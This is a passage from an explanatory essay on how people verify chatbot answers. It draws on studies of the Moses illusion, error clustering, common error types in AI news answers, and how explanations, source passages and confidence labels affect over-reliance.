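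The illusion depends on the wrong name belonging to the same subject as the right one. Moses and Noah are both figures from the Bible, and when Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon, people stopped falling for it. The other details also have to fit. In a 1993 experiment listed in *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), Barton and Sanford asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. In one version, 26 per cent noticed the problem when the story was about a plane crash, compared with 80 per cent for a bicycle crash. Burials are a familiar part of news about plane crashes, so the question sounded normal.

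*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) describes how Reder and Kusbit (1991) tried to find out why people miss these errors. One possibility was that people notice the wrong name and politely ignore it. If so, they should find it easier to report the errors than to ignore them. But people asked to report errors were slower and made more mistakes than people asked to answer the gist of the question.

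People spent at least as long on the wrong name when they missed it as when they caught it, which suggests that careless reading wasn't the cause. To test whether people fail to recall the facts, Reder and Kusbit had participants study the correct facts beforehand. This made their answers faster and more accurate but didn't help them catch more of the errors.

Reder and Kusbit arrived at partial matching by ruling out the other explanations they considered. On this account, people compare a sentence with what they remember and accept it once enough of it fits. Kamas and colleagues argue that memory has to work this way, because people seldom hear a fact twice in the same words and would recognise very little if they needed an exact match. An explanation that Reder and Kusbit did not consider could still be right, but partial matching accounts well for the difference between Moses and Nixon.

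Speckmann and Unkelbach ran the version most like the India question, with multiple-choice answers that always included "can't say". In their first experiment, 98 students answered 40 questions, half of which contained a wrong name or detail. For these faulty questions, the students gave the answer to the correct version 49 per cent of the time and chose "can't say" 39 per cent of the time. They also chose "can't say" for 11 per cent of the questions without errors. In two later experiments, participants could win or lose money on their answers, but this reduced the illusion only slightly. People with a lot at stake may therefore miss near matches too, even if they are more willing to check.

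People who miss the error may still sense that something is wrong. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) had participants give a first answer under time pressure while doing a second mental task, then gave them unlimited time to reconsider. Those who fell for the illusion were less confident than they were on sound questions, even in their rushed first answers. A slight doubt about a page may therefore be worth acting on. In the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues, a mismatch with what participants already knew was one thing that prompted them to open the source.

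General suspicion is of limited use. In one experiment by Kamas and colleagues, students studied facts before the questions, with either the name (NOAH) or the answer (TWO) in capitals. They missed 24 per cent of the errors when the name had been in capitals, compared with 33 per cent when the answer had been. But they also got fewer of the sound questions right when the name had been in capitals, 90 per cent compared with 94. Kamas and colleagues found no detectable change in people's ability to tell faulty questions from sound ones, so capitalising the name seems to have made people more willing to object to any question.

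Hard-to-read print had a similar effect. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* reports that it helped people notice the wrong name but also lowered their share of correct answers to questions without an error. A warning to distrust chatbots could likewise reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance.

Thinking about a specific difference looks more promising. In another experiment by Kamas and colleagues, some Moses-type questions came after a question that highlighted how the wrong term differed from the right one. Büttner reports that people caught 59 per cent of the errors after such a question and 47 per cent after an irrelevant one.

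### Pictures that prove nothing

People can also be more likely to believe a claim when they see related material that contains no evidence for it. *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the claim that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. More people judged it true when it appeared beside a photo of macadamia nuts, although the photo gave no evidence of the plant's ancestry.

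Newman and some of the same colleagues had first reported this effect in 2012. They showed students the names of celebrities, half of them with a photo of the person at work. Some students had to judge quickly whether the claim that the celebrity was alive was true, and others judged the claim that the celebrity was dead. The photos made students more likely to answer "true" to either claim, mainly when the name was unfamiliar, even though a photo of someone at a podium might reasonably suggest that the person is alive.

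Short written descriptions had much the same effect as the photos. A description might give only the person's sex, ethnicity, hair, occupation and an object such as a podium. The effect therefore probably does not depend on people's trust in photographs. The researchers suggested that related details make it easier for people to imagine the claim or to think of things that seem to support it, and that people then mistake this ease for evidence. They could not tell which process was responsible.

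*The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) reports that the effect can last beyond the first few seconds. But Newman and colleagues found that it depends on the context in which people judge the claims. In *Photographs and the Misinformation Effect*, Bogart, Loftus and colleagues added photos to an experiment on how false information distorts memory and found no increase in "true" answers.

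### How far this applies to chatbots

Participants in the Moses and photo experiments did not use chatbots or check one text against another. People who hear the Moses question have to compare it with their own memory. Someone checking an AI answer can put it next to the web page and reread both, which should make mismatches easier to catch. But a web page may run to thousands of words and mention the age limit only once. Partial matching could plausibly explain why people accept near matches on the web, but these experiments can't show how large the effect would be there.

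The photo experiments are a little less like checking a chatbot's answer. Their participants made quick judgements, in one case within three seconds, and most of the claims were trivia. A page on the same subject probably also makes a chatbot's claim easier to imagine, particularly when the subject is unfamiliar, and people often ask chatbots about unfamiliar subjects. The closest test is Ding and colleagues' experiment with random citations, where any rise in trust was small and uncertain, but most of those links led to unrelated subjects.

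Researchers have observed parts of this process in people using AI. Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed that titles that fit the subject made sources seem relevant when they weren't. Yazan and colleagues found that opening more web pages did not predict right answers to questions with many near matches. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most people who opened a link under a wrong answer still failed to reject it. None of these studies separated the effect of topical matches from other reasons for failure, such as giving up early or reading an inaccurate page. A direct test would give people the same claim with different pages, some stating all of it and some only part, and count how many people accepted the claim with each kind of page.

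### Find the sentence and tick off each condition

To tell whether a page supports a claim or only covers the same subject, a reader can find the sentence that states the claim and check it for each of the claim's conditions. Listing the conditions before opening the page helps, because a missing one can be hard to notice in a fluent article. For the syrup dose, the conditions are the product, the amount, the number of times a day and the child's age. For the India fund, they are the firm, the amount, the purpose and the year.

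Searching for a condition that might be wrong is a better way to find the sentence in a long page than searching for the subject. The syrup's name appears on every page about the syrup, so finding it proves little. Searching for "age" or "years" leads to the part that could contradict the chatbot. A word search can fail when the page uses different words, as several people in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues discovered, so it is worth looking through the headings or tables before giving up.

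The ticked conditions all have to refer to the same thing. A product name from one paragraph and a dose from another may refer to different strengths of the medicine, just as the three invented India pages refer to different deals. A condition without a tick has to be checked in another source, and if the page contradicts a condition, that is a reason not to rely on the claim.

This takes longer than glancing at a title, and participants in the same study found comparing claims with sources laborious. The extra time probably helps. In a 1997 experiment on Moses-type questions, listed by Büttner, people missed 18 per cent of the errors when the instructions stressed accuracy and 33 per cent when the instructions gave accuracy and speed equal weight. For most answers the list is short anyway. The parent can tick off the product, the 5 ml and the three times a day against the leaflet in the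 syrup box, and will then find "children aged six and over" where the chatbot had written two.

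## What one correct detail says about the rest of an answer

A data scientist in a study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues was using ChatGPT to summarise a paper. It had given her inaccurate quotations before, so she looked up the second quotation in the original. Its two halves were in separate sentences of the same paragraph. She decided "it's correct" and did not check the other three quotations. Visani Scozzi and colleagues describe this as a "state of trust" brought on by a successful check.

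The check was less successful than she thought. ChatGPT had joined parts of two sentences into a quotation the author never wrote, and joining sentences this way can change their meaning. Even if the quotation had matched exactly, how much that should have raised her confidence in the other three would depend on how errors are spread across answers.

### Three claims out of ten

Suppose an answer contains ten claims, each with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one claim makes a mistake in another no more likely. The chance that all ten are right is

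$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

The reader checks three claims and finds them right. Only seven can still be wrong, so the chance becomes

$$0.95^{7} \approx 0.70$$

The reader has learned nothing about the other seven claims, each of which still has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. The answer looks safer only because the check has ruled out three possible errors.

Now suppose that errors cluster, meaning that some answers contain far more of them than others. Say 80 per cent of answers are good, with 1 per cent of their claims wrong, and 20 per cent are poor, with 30 per cent wrong. The reader can't tell which kind this one is. Before any check, the chance that all ten claims are right is

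$$0.80 \times 0.99^{10} + 0.20 \times 0.70^{10} \approx 0.73$$

Three checked claims would all be right in 97 per cent of good answers (0.99³) but only 34 per cent of poor ones (0.70³). The likelihood ratio is about 2.8, so the odds that this is a good answer rise from 4 to 1 to about 11 to 1, or 92 per cent. The chance that all ten claims are right is now

$$0.92 \times 0.99^{7} + 0.08 \times 0.70^{7} \approx 0.86$$

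| | Independent errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| All ten claims right, before checking | 60% | 73% |
| All ten claims right, after three are confirmed | 70% | 86% |
| Chance that an unchecked claim is wrong, before checking | 5% | 6.8% |
| The same, after three are confirmed | 5% | 3.4% |
| The same, after one turns out to be wrong | 5% | 27% |

When errors cluster in some answers, confirming three claims halves the chance that any other claim in the same answer is wrong. Finding one wrong claim raises that chance by much more, because the answer is probably a poor one.

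So it matters how the reader classifies a doubtful result, such as the data scientist's quotation. With the clustered figures, counting one claim as correct lowers the chance of an error in each of the others from 6.8 per cent to 5.4 per cent, while counting it as wrong raises that chance to 27 per cent.

These calculations assume that the reader recognises every wrong claim they check. For a reader who recognises only 60 per cent of the wrong claims they check, three apparent confirmations would raise the chance that all ten claims are right to only 66 per cent if errors are independent, and 81 per cent if they cluster.

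### Whether errors cluster in practice

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM (a Google tool that answers from a user's documents) up to 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. They found unsupported statements in 12 of 40 answers. The paper's averages imply about 36 such statements. If these had been spread randomly, about 24 answers would have contained at least one, so the errors were clearly clustered. Some of the clustering came from differences between the tools, since Gemini's faulty answers averaged four errors and ChatGPT's averaged 1.5. The sample was small, and one person marked all the answers.

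Answers to hard questions may also contain more errors than answers to easy ones. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) tested 18 AI agents (language models with software that lets them search and use other tools) on 230 financial questions taken from real requests. Quality scores fell from 89.44 out of 100 on direct look-ups to 79.18 on the most complex tasks. The scores also reflect reasoning and completeness, so the drop is only indirect evidence that factual errors are more common in answers to hard questions.

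Answers with a single error are common too. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of AI answers in Arabic, many answers were plausible apart from a factual error in one place. A reader who checks only the other claims in such an answer won't find the error.

In biographies written by GPT-4o, an error had little effect on the accuracy of the facts that followed. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, since a model builds each sentence on the text before it and one error might lead to others. An error made the next fact slightly more likely to be wrong, with a correlation of about 0.1, but had no detectable effect on later facts. They also planted errors in opening sentences, such as a wrong date of birth for Harrison Ford, and had the model continue. About 91 per cent of the facts in the later sentences were right whether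 or not the opening had been altered.

These results show that errors rarely spread from one sentence to the next, but errors could still cluster in certain biographies. A biography of an obscure person could be less accurate from beginning to end. Zhao and colleagues compared each biography's errors with that biography's own average, which removes any difference between good and poor biographies. Their method would find no correlation even in the example above, where a fifth of answers have an error rate of 30 per cent.

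### The easy details and the likely errors

The calculations also assume that the three checked claims are as likely to be wrong as the other seven. People who check the easiest claims may be picking the ones least likely to be wrong. Success, a business website, tells readers to look for "specific names, dates, statistics or quotes" and verify them, which it says takes less than a minute. An error in one of these is a useful warning, but an answer can get all its names and dates right and still be wrong about causes, conditions or whether the information is current.

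Many examples come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study organised by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them. Sourcing was the most common problem (31 per cent of answers), followed by accuracy (20 per cent) and missing context (14 per cent).

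Those percentages are now history. Even then, the BBC's own evaluations had improved within six months, from significant problems in 51 per cent of answers to 37 per cent. The kinds of mistake are still instructive:

- **Outdated facts.** Copilot named Francis as the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death. It also reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing an article from 2006.
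- **Changed conditions.** Gemini wrote that it would become illegal to buy disposable vapes in the UK, when the new law covered selling and supplying them.
- **False causes.** Copilot implied that Elon Musk had resigned as an adviser to President Trump because of the row over whether he had made a Nazi salute.
- **Wrong order of events.** ChatGPT wrote that police reopened a murder investigation after a man's conviction was quashed. According to the BBC article it cited, they had done so while the appeal was still under way.

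In the murder case, a reader could have confirmed the man's name, the police force and the new investigation without noticing the error. The errors in one of Perplexity's answers, about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, were just as hard to catch with a quick search. The answer quoted a union leader on pay cuts of "up to £8,000". She had said that, and the figure was right, but Perplexity had reworded the rest of the sentence inside the quotation marks. It also seems to have invented two other quotations in the same answer.

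Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found fewer significant problems in answers to simple factual questions. They found them in 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, compared with 46 per cent of answers about why the United States had bombed Yemen. But the rate was 47 per cent when the question was how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar, so a number that keeps changing is not safe to trust.

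Hagar and colleagues also found that the tools tended to present one person's opinion as a general fact, or to add an unsupported remark about whom a document was for. The researchers think these errors are harder to spot than a wrong name or date because they sound plausible. Most of the errors did not involve invented names or numbers.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes ten weeks of daily chatbot tests with 22 questions. Many answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented old information as current or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

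In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts blindly reviewed 100 claims about heart treatment that an automatic checker had accepted. They found five wrong, all of which slightly misstated a limit or category in the guidelines rather than inventing one. Two gave a threshold of 175 heartbeats a minute instead of 170, and another left 130 out of a blood pressure range that should have included it. Someone who checked only that the guidelines set such a threshold, and didn't compare the exact figures, would have accepted these claims.

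Looking up the exact figure can fail too. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in papers written by AI research agents. Of 53 unsupported numerical claims, 47 used a real value from the agent's own files, but from the wrong experiment, measure or run; the other six values weren't in the files. A reader who searched the files for one of those 47 numbers would have found it. As with the $5 billion India fund, the reader also has to check what the number refers to.

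AI tools that write long research reports can also introduce errors when they combine their material. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and Wang, 2026) traced mistakes through systems in which several agents search for information and pass it on. In one system, AI-Q, 84.7 per cent of the mistakes in the final report began with the agent that coordinated the others. About 31 per cent of those were unsupported statements, and the rest were problems with citations, which don't necessarily make a sentence false.

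*DeepFact* (2026) lists errors that such reports can contain. One is dropping a phrase such as "in low-resource settings", which turns a limited finding into a general one. Another is announcing a correct but misleading "50% gain" when the starting point was 0.2 per cent, so that the gain is a tenth of a percentage point. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) adds neglected contradictions and biased sourcing, which a reader could easily miss when comparing one sentence with one page.

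Accuracy can also depend on where a claim appears. In the biographies that Zhao and colleagues studied, 97 per cent of the facts in the first sentence were right, compared with about 91 per cent in the rest. They think the model starts with the facts it has learned best and then falls back on less certain details. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that the last fifth of a long summary was usually the least faithful to the original document, although one of their four models, Mistral, was an exception. These were older and mostly small models. Still, a reader who checks only the opening of a long answer may be checking its most accurate part.

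Names and references are still worth checking. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports that invented citation details were widespread in answers to scholarly questions, but the experts reviewing them rarely noticed. One expert noticed only because the system had got that expert's own name wrong. Experts found many more of these errors after the researchers gave them a list of error types to look for. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) sorts incorrect citations into nine types, ranging from factual errors, which are fairly easy to detect, to errors of meaning, which take a close understanding of the source to detect.

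Another invented example shows how choosing the easy claims to check can mislead a reader. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and that errors in them are independent. Six are simple details, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and four are conditions or causes, each with a 15 per cent chance.

| What the reader checks and confirms | Chance that all ten claims are right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99⁶ × 0.85⁴ ≈ 49% |
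| Three simple details | 0.99³ × 0.85⁴ ≈ 51% |
| Three conditions or causes | 0.99⁶ × 0.85 ≈ 80% |

If the reader recognises only 60 per cent of the errors in conditions and causes, the last figure falls to 65 per cent, which is still far better than 51 per cent.

Clustering doesn't help much if the easy details are nearly always right. A model can reliably get a person's name right and still be unreliable about what they did. If names are right 99 per cent of the time in good answers and 97 per cent in poor ones, three correct names have a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, compared with 2.8 for the three claims in the earlier example.

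### Checking the claim that a decision depends on

Someone in a hurry may still be right to check only one claim. In the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues, another participant, a PhD student, was using ChatGPT to understand the data behind a paper. She noticed that it had written "GPT-4" where the paper said "GPT-4V", and let the mistake pass because "it amounts to the same thing". But when she saw "prior research" in the summary, she checked what that meant and where the data came from.

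The PhD student and the data scientist both checked selectively, but the student checked the part of the summary she was going to use, so she did not need to assume that the rest was right. The wrong model name made a poor answer more likely, which was a reason for extra care, but correcting it would have done little for her task.

The earlier rule for deciding whether a claim is worth checking also works for comparing claims. Under that rule, checking the syrup's dose, which includes the age limit, was worth £15.

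Suppose the claim that the syrup relieves a blocked nose has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, that the parent would spot 95 per cent of such errors, and that a useless bottle would waste £10. By the same rule, checking it is worth

0.01 × 0.95 × £10 ≈ 10p

The parent may be able to confirm what the syrup is for in a few seconds from the front of the box, while finding the age limit in the leaflet could take several minutes. Checking the age limit is still better, even at a cost of £1. If the leaflet says "six and over", the parent can decide not to give the syrup to a four-year-old without knowing whether anything else in the reply is true.

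A reader can find the claim that matters by asking which one would change their decision if it were wrong. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found that ChatGPT described travel insurance as mandatory for visits to the Schengen states, the European countries without routine checks at their shared borders. The law requires it only for people travelling on a visa, which UK residents don't need. A British traveller who searched for the rule could confirm that it exists without checking whom it applies to, and buy a policy for the wrong reason. Words such as "mandatory" and "always" are a good place to look for a missing condition. Copilot, for example, wrongly told Which? that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed.

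This approach is harder for people who are new to a subject. They may not know that a medicine has an age limit, or that insurance rules depend on visas. They also can't tell when an answer leaves out a warning.

When it isn't obvious what to check, disagreement between AI systems may help. In the cardiology study, a second AI model disputed some of the claims that the automatic checker had accepted. Experts found that 27.3 per cent of the disputed claims they reviewed were wrong, compared with 2.2 per cent of claims picked at random, although these rates are based on only five errors.

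Six of the 16 researchers whom Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed put off checking claims until they were ready to use them in a paper, a thesis or other work. This avoids checking claims that never get used. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that people who wait may never check, and that an unchecked claim may influence other decisions in the meantime.

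## Passages, explanations and confidence labels as aids to checking

Checking an answer takes effort, so some AI tools display aids beside it: passages from the source, an explanation of why the answer is right, or a label showing the level of confidence. A passage is evidence, but the reader still has to decide whether it supports the claim. A label such as "high confidence" gives the system's conclusion without the grounds for it. An explanation may point to evidence that the reader can inspect, or it may only state that the evidence exists.

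### Three aids for the same answers

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared passages and explanations directly. They had 162 American adults judge answers that a language model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. The five answers for each article covered points such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had also asked the model for plausible but incorrect ones. For a study that used motion-activated cameras, for example, the wrong answer was "drones with thermal cameras".

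One group of 54 people could open the whole article. Another group saw three paragraphs that a search program had picked from it because their wording was closest to the answer. A third group saw only an AI explanation of the answer.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
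| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last two rows follow from the others. Correct judgements consist of right answers accepted and wrong answers caught, while accepted answers consist of right answers accepted and wrong answers missed. Subtracting one from the other leaves the wrong answers caught minus those missed. If *h* is the hit rate, the figures for the explanation group give

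$$0.808 - 0.865 = 0.3h - 0.3(1-h)$$

so *h* is about 0.40.

Passages cut checking time by more than a quarter, and explanations cut it further, with no detectable loss of overall accuracy in either case. But explanations greatly changed the kind of mistake people made. People given an explanation accepted nearly every right answer and missed most of the wrong ones. They felt just as sure of their judgements as the other groups, at 4.2 out of 5.

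Acceptance was therefore a much weaker sign that an answer was right in the explanation group. Overall, 70 per cent of the answers were right. Among the answers people accepted, the share was 89 per cent for those given the whole article, 91 per cent for those given passages and 79 per cent for those given an explanation.

Passages also had a drawback, since people who saw them rejected about one right answer in six. This matters little if readers who doubt an answer go on to open the full document, but more if they discard it.

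Irons and colleagues generated the explanations by instructing the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether or not it was. For some wrong answers the model instead explained why they were wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. Participants read that "a different AI will check the answer", but the explanations came from the same model that had produced the answers. The experiment is therefore a good test of one-sided explanations, but it may exaggerate the harm from a model instructed to look for errors.

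The effect also depended on the kind of answer. For short facts, such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article were more accurate than people with explanations, and most of the explanation group's extra acceptances were of these answers. One such answer was that feeding predators had cut nest losses from 53 to 22 per cent and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130 per cent. Checking that answer takes several comparisons, and it is easier to accept a fluent explanation of why it is right. Passages may also be inadequate for checking such answers, because three paragraphs can leave out something the reader needs. Irons and colleagues treat this comparison as preliminary because they had not planned it in advance.

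### When the explanation is wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found that people checked claims faster with explanations but caught fewer errors. They gave 80 people claims, half of them true, from a game in which players write statements about Wikipedia articles to fool each other. One group saw only the claims. Each of the other four groups also saw one of the following: ten Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's explanation of whether the claim was true, ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, or the passages and the explanation together.

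People took 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and 1.0 minute with the explanation, but their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 73 and 74 per cent. The table divides the claims by whether ChatGPT's explanation gave the right verdict, which it did for 78 per cent of them.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
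| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed the difference. Those who rejected a wrong explanation had usually noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim false and then gave facts that showed it was true.

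When ChatGPT argued both for and against a claim instead of giving a verdict, people over-relied on it less. But they also lost much of the benefit when ChatGPT was right, because it could argue well for a falsehood. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. In its supporting argument, ChatGPT repeated the false ranking and attributed it to Wikipedia, but in its opposing argument it correctly ranked him fifth.

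People given both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim and showed no clear gain over those given the passages alone. But with only 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The model was GPT-3.5, and current models make far fewer mistakes on such claims. That changes the comparison. If people's accuracy in each column stayed the same, explanations would beat passages overall whenever they were right more than about 70 per cent of the time:

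$$0.87q + 0.35(1-q) > 0.79q + 0.54(1-q) \quad \text{when} \quad q > 0.70$$

Here *q* is the share of explanations that are right. As a model improves, its explanations become more useful on average, but its remaining errors don't become easier to catch. Someone who only wants a quick answer may reasonably prefer the explanation, but someone checking because a mistake would be serious should prefer the passages.

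### What people read into a confidence label

A confidence label takes less time to read than an explanation, but people interpret it differently. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29, all regular AI users, and showed them designs for a chatbot that rated its own answers. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source.

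Several interviewees switched between meanings of confidence during the same interview. One woman, who treated high confidence as a replacement for checking, said, "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

Warren and colleagues then tested several designs on 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person studied a screenshot of one conversation about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and came with one of these:

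- a "high confidence" or "low confidence" label, either as plain text or in a chat bubble;
- a percentage, which was 85 for high confidence and 30 for low;
- icons for the sources;
- source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach";
- nothing.

Participants rated their trust in the chatbot, learned whether its answer was right, and rated it again. In the first ratings, trust was highest with plain labels and lowest with percentages, but the difference was small, about an eighth of the typical spread between people. This is a little surprising, since most interviewees had said they preferred percentages.

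People also rated answers as slightly more accurate when the label showed high confidence (3.77 out of 5) than when it showed low confidence (3.62). The researchers had assigned the labels regardless of whether the answers were right, so the labels had a likelihood ratio of 1. They still affected people's ratings as much as the answers' correctness did.

Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences in trust between the designs disappeared, as one would expect, because a label adds nothing when the reader already knows the answer. On average, trust fell more among people who had seen a sign of high confidence. A chatbot that overstates its confidence may therefore lose users' trust later, but only if they find out about its mistakes.

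Participants couldn't open a source, so the icons could make an answer look well supported without helping anyone check it. Because the experiment measured only impressions, it doesn't show whether labels or icons change how often or how well people check answers.

In a smaller experiment for *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues asked 208 people to imagine that they were publishing fact-checks. For each of eight claims, an AI system gave a verdict of true or false and stated how certain it was. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used 62.6 per cent of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5 per cent of the low-certainty ones, even though the researchers had balanced the claims so that certainty was unrelated to accuracy. Relying more on high-certainty verdicts is sensible only if real systems are more often right when they are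 certain.

### Cheaper evidence or a ready verdict

These results fit the account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the ease of accepting it. If so, an explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier, especially if the task is hard to do alone. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance more when they took less effort to understand.

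A person can compare a suggested route through a maze with the maze on the screen. But in the experiments by Irons and colleagues and Si and colleagues, people who saw only an explanation had no article or passage to compare it with. They could look for contradictions within the explanation, but that wouldn't reveal a falsehood that was consistent with the rest of it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites a similar argument by Fok and Weld that explanations seldom improve joint decisions because they don't help people verify the answer.

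The rule for when a check is worth making, *p* × *h* × *L* > *c*, separates the two effects. Showing the evidence lowers *c*, the cost of a check. If a chatbot showed the dosage paragraph from the syrup's leaflet, the parent's cost might fall from £1 to 10p. With a 5 per cent error rate (*p*) and a 60 per cent hit rate (*h*), checking would then be worthwhile if the possible loss (*L*) were above about £3, rather than £33.

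A verdict also lowers the cost, but it can reduce the hit rate at the same time. Suppose that the parent caught wrong answers at the rates found by Irons and colleagues. With £500 at stake, a check with the whole document would be worth

0.05 × 0.74 × £500 = £18.50

and a check with only an explanation would be worth

0.05 × 0.40 × £500 = £10

The parent would save about 20 seconds and lose £8.50 of protection. With passages, the check would be worth about £20 and take 13 seconds less than with the whole document. A verdict can do further harm if the parent concludes from it that *p* is close to zero and doesn't check at all.

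### Explanations that helped people catch errors

If this account is right, explanations should help when readers can test them against something in front of them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 suggested an answer to each question, and the researchers chose the questions so that four of the ten suggestions were wrong. Each group of 20 students saw the suggested answers either alone or with one kind of help.

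| Help with ChatGPT's answer | Followed it when right | Corrected it when wrong | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations helped students both to accept right answers and to correct wrong ones. The students who saw them were the only group to score higher than the 60 per cent that ChatGPT scored alone. The question contained everything needed to judge the argument, so students could check each step against the text. The probabilities helped little, and Cohen and colleagues note that the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

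Explanations did not have this benefit on visual puzzles, where people work out the missing shape in a pattern. Students who read an explanation corrected only 16.2 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5 per cent, though the difference could be due to chance. In a separate test with 27 students, reading an explanation made them more confident but not more accurate. The whole puzzle was on the screen, so having the evidence available was not enough. Cohen and colleagues suggest that translating a verbal explanation into shapes takes extra mental work. But the two tasks also used different AI models, so the reason is uncertain.

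The layout of an explanation can also make its steps easier to test. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 people look for mistakes in worked answers to school maths problems. Some read the working as ordinary text, while others used interactive versions that showed it as highlighted steps, simple code or a diagram, with the numbers from the problem beside it in matching colours. Accuracy was 73.5 per cent with ordinary text and between 80.6 and 85.6 per cent with the interactive versions, which people also checked slightly faster.

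However, 450 of the 500 worked answers in the pool contained a mistake. Participants who came to expect a mistake in every answer would have done well, so the experiment provides little evidence of how these layouts affect people who are used to a chatbot being right.

*HoT* (2025) suggests that highlighting can make wrong answers harder to spot. In the study, 63 students judged answers to maths and reading questions, and half the answers were wrong. Some students saw coloured highlights linking facts in the answer to the same facts in the question. They took 47 seconds on average, compared with 62 for students without highlights, and recognised 84 per cent of right answers, compared with 79. But they recognised only 55 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 72.

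This aid made evidence easier to inspect but still increased over-reliance, probably because the highlights showed where the answer had used facts from the question, and an answer can use the right facts but reason badly from them. To a hurried reader, matching colours look like support, as does a page on the right subject. An aid has to make it easy to inspect the part that could be wrong. In the syrup example, highlighting "5 ml" in both the reply and the leaflet would reassure the parent, while showing "aged two" next to "aged six" would expose the mistake.

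### Evidence beside the verdict

Many real tools give a verdict and evidence together, as the system in *Show me the evidence* did. It placed two source documents beside each verdict, and participants could open them with one click. Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In the online experiment by Kim and colleagues, people clicked on a link for about a quarter of the answers that had one. Having the documents beside the verdict probably encouraged participants in *Show me the evidence* to open them, but they also had a fact-checking job to do and only two documents to read for each claim.

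Some participants also saw an explanation that quoted the documents and described how they related to the verdict. Only 55 to 57 per cent of these participants opened every document, compared with 83 per cent of those without an explanation. Yet they were not detectably more likely to use a wrong verdict.

| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
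| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the system's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The explanations gave people specific passages to look up, and some participants reported finding errors that way. Participants could also easily be cautious, because they could ask for more research without proving a verdict wrong. Someone using a chatbot at home usually has to do that research alone.

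Some participants who had the documents open still trusted them too easily. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and these participants judged a document's reliability by whether it contained statistics, even though the statistics could be for the wrong year.

### Warnings

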